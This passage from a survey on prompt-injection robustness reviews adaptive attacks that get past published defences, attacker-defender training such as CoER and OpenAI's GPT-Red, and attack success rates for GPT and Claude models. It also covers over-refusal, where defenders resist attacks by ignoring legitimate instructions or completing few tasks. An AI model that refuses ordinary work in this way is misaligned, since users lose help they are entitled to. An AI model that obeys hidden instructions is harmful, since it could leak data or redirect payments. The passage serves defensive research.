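An attack's success is also harder to score than in a game. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no general grader can tell whether an agent followed a hidden instruction, because the same response may be right for one request and wrong for another. Test designers therefore write a specific check for each attack, but these checks can miss partial successes. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated tasks for language model agents, one attack required the agent to book an expensive hotel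 and send out personal information. Its success rate was 0%, although the agent often did one of the two. A weak model may also look robust because it tries to follow the hidden instruction but lacks the skill to carry it out.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, using gradients, search, reinforcement learning and a competition with over 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

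Two defences that add instructions to the model's prompt let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model trained on known attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four detectors that screen text for signs of an attack did little better, with three failing more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

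These results resemble those for game and control agents, where training against one fixed attacker often gave little protection against a different one. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training works only if the attacks adapt to the model during training, and then only for the kinds of attack used.

### Training the attacker and defender together

Joint training treats the attacker and defender as players in a game. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers, and a reward model rates the answer from −1 to 1. The defender is trained to raise the rating and the attacker to lower it. A plain refusal scores 0, so at an exact equilibrium no prompt can push the defender's average rating below 0. If one could, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by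 refusing. But training only approximates an equilibrium, and the reward model may rate a harmful answer as safe.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, apply joint training to agents that use tools. Programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. The defender's reward is

$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{task completed, attack failed} \\ -0.2 & \text{task not completed, attack failed} \\ -1 & \text{attack succeeded} \end{cases}$$

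The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0.05 for a correctly formatted attack that fails, and 0 otherwise. The defender can't make up for leaking a password by also completing the task. A defender that always gives up gets −0.2, while one that completes every task unless an attack succeeds averages more than that as long as attacks succeed less than 60% of the time.

The method has three stages:

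1. Train the attacker to imitate successful attacks by two other language models, so that it wins often enough to learn.
2. Train both sides with PPO, each against current and past versions of the other. The defender also practises on fixed attacks and on tasks without an attack.
3. Let the trained attackers attack two stronger "teacher" models. Keep the runs in which the teacher completed the task safely, and train the defender to imitate them.

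The second stage resembles league training, and the third uses the teachers as expert policies. All the defenders in the table started from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. The adaptive attacker had fixed weights but revised later injections after seeing how the agent responded to earlier ones.

| Training | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
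|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| PPO against fixed attacks | 75.6% | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Joint, current opponents only | 80.0% | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint, with past opponents | 79.2% | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| All three stages | 80.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Joint training helped, but most of the improvement came from imitating the teachers. In a separate comparison, having the untrained model imitate the same teachers under fixed attacks, without joint training, lowered the success rate of attacks against it to 15.0%. Using the trained attackers to collect the demonstrations lowered the rate to 6.0%, and also starting from the jointly trained defender lowered it to 0.25%. The student had a good example to copy, because one teacher was already very robust, with a rate of 0.4%.

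The final defender also resisted new attacks when Zhang and colleagues froze it and continued training one of its old attackers. These attacks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. When four past attackers had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases.

Attacks from a different model succeeded more often. On an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote adaptive attacks, 14.1% succeeded against the final defender, 15.8% against the jointly trained one and 37.4% against the untrained model. The benchmark also used different tasks, so the attacker may not be the only reason for the difference. But the defender's own attackers all started from the same base model as the defender, and may have missed weaknesses that another model would find.

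### A trained attacker for a production model

OpenAI used a similar approach on a much larger scale. It trained an attacker called GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5, with roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Choose a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may write and a harmful goal.
2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit one.
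3. Give the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it reached its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed the user's task.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. When trained against many defenders, it searched for weaknesses specific to each, and attacks that worked on one often failed against another. In smaller experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker also became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker.

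OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. A year earlier, people had done better than automated search in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

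Results were weaker on harder tests, which used material that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training: the more successful half of the attacks, some datasets, and all coding tasks in which the model works as an agent. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Scoring errors make 100% unattainable, but many attacks may still have succeeded.

As in the Go experiments, the attacker's success rate during joint training fell when the defender learned to stop a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. But GPT-5.6 seems to generalise from the attacks in its training better than KataGo did.

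The Go tests were also more demanding in one respect, because the adversaries trained further against the defended programs. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but GPT-Red's training had ended before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. An equivalent test would require training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6.

### Current models and hidden instructions

Anthropic tests its models with adaptive attacks on a browser agent. The table shows how often a single attack attempt succeeded against models that reasoned in writing before acting and had no additional safeguards. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from VentureBeat's account of an earlier system card, and the others come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

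| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% |

Newer models are mostly more robust, but Mythos 5 was far easier to attack than the earlier Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5 was also more robust than the larger Opus 5, so robustness doesn't depend only on general ability.

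Safeguards outside the model lower these rates further. With them, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but even in similar scenarios the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

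OpenAI's tests also found higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools than for direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in Wallace and colleagues' version of the public competition, which involved tools but none of the safeguards around the deployed model.

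OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). The 2026 results show that attacks have become much harder, but a 1% success rate still matters when an attacker can show the same text to thousands of agents.

### Training without needless refusals

A model can resist attacks by doing very little. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a defender from earlier work on chat safety let through 2.4% of adaptive attacks but completed only 7.6% of tasks without an attack. It came from a different base model, so its training may not be the only reason.

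If every document in safety training contains an attack, an agent can earn full reward by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document. It would then fail a user who asked it to work through a to-do list in a file. Including ordinary tasks in training corrects this, because the agent loses reward when it ignores a legitimate instruction or refuses a harmless request.

*CoDeL* (2026) mixes attacked and clean versions of its training tasks. Zhang and colleagues include tasks without attacks in both the joint training and the demonstrations. Their final defender completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the untrained model. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses several reward signals to balance safety against usefulness. OpenAI checks separately for needless refusals and reports that GPT-5.6's added robustness didn't reduce its normal capabilities.

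The same balance matters for requests that are harmful in themselves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. In results also from September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but responded badly to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

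### Where the analogy to games and robots fails

A perfect Go player would be perfectly robust, but a language model may lack the information it needs to make the right choice, however capable it is. For example, if an email from a colleague asks the model to send an invoice to a new address, the model may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the request is genuine or fraudulent.

The mathematical guarantees are weaker too. Certificates for altered observations require a limit on the size of the change, which text doesn't have. The equilibrium guarantee for two-player games requires one side's gain to be the other's loss, but in Zhang and colleagues' game the defender can fail at its task without the attacker gaining anything. An equilibrium of their game therefore might not protect the defender against an attacker with a different aim, such as getting the defender to waste the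 user's time.

Unlike game agents, language models learn from a vast range of text before safety training begins, which may help them recognise a new attack as similar to an old one. This could explain why GPT-5.6 resisted many attacks in settings it hadn't trained on, though values trained into a model don't always carry over to new situations.

Developers can also keep changing the agent while people are attacking it, whereas the Go experiments kept each victim fixed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using a trained attacker to find weaknesses in a browser agent so that the company can fix them before criminals exploit them. According to ITPro, OpenAI continually trains updated agents on the attacks that currently work best. Developers can also limit the damage of a successful attack by restricting what the agent may do without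 permission. An agent that is unsure about an invoice can ask the user, an option KataGo doesn't have when choosing a move.
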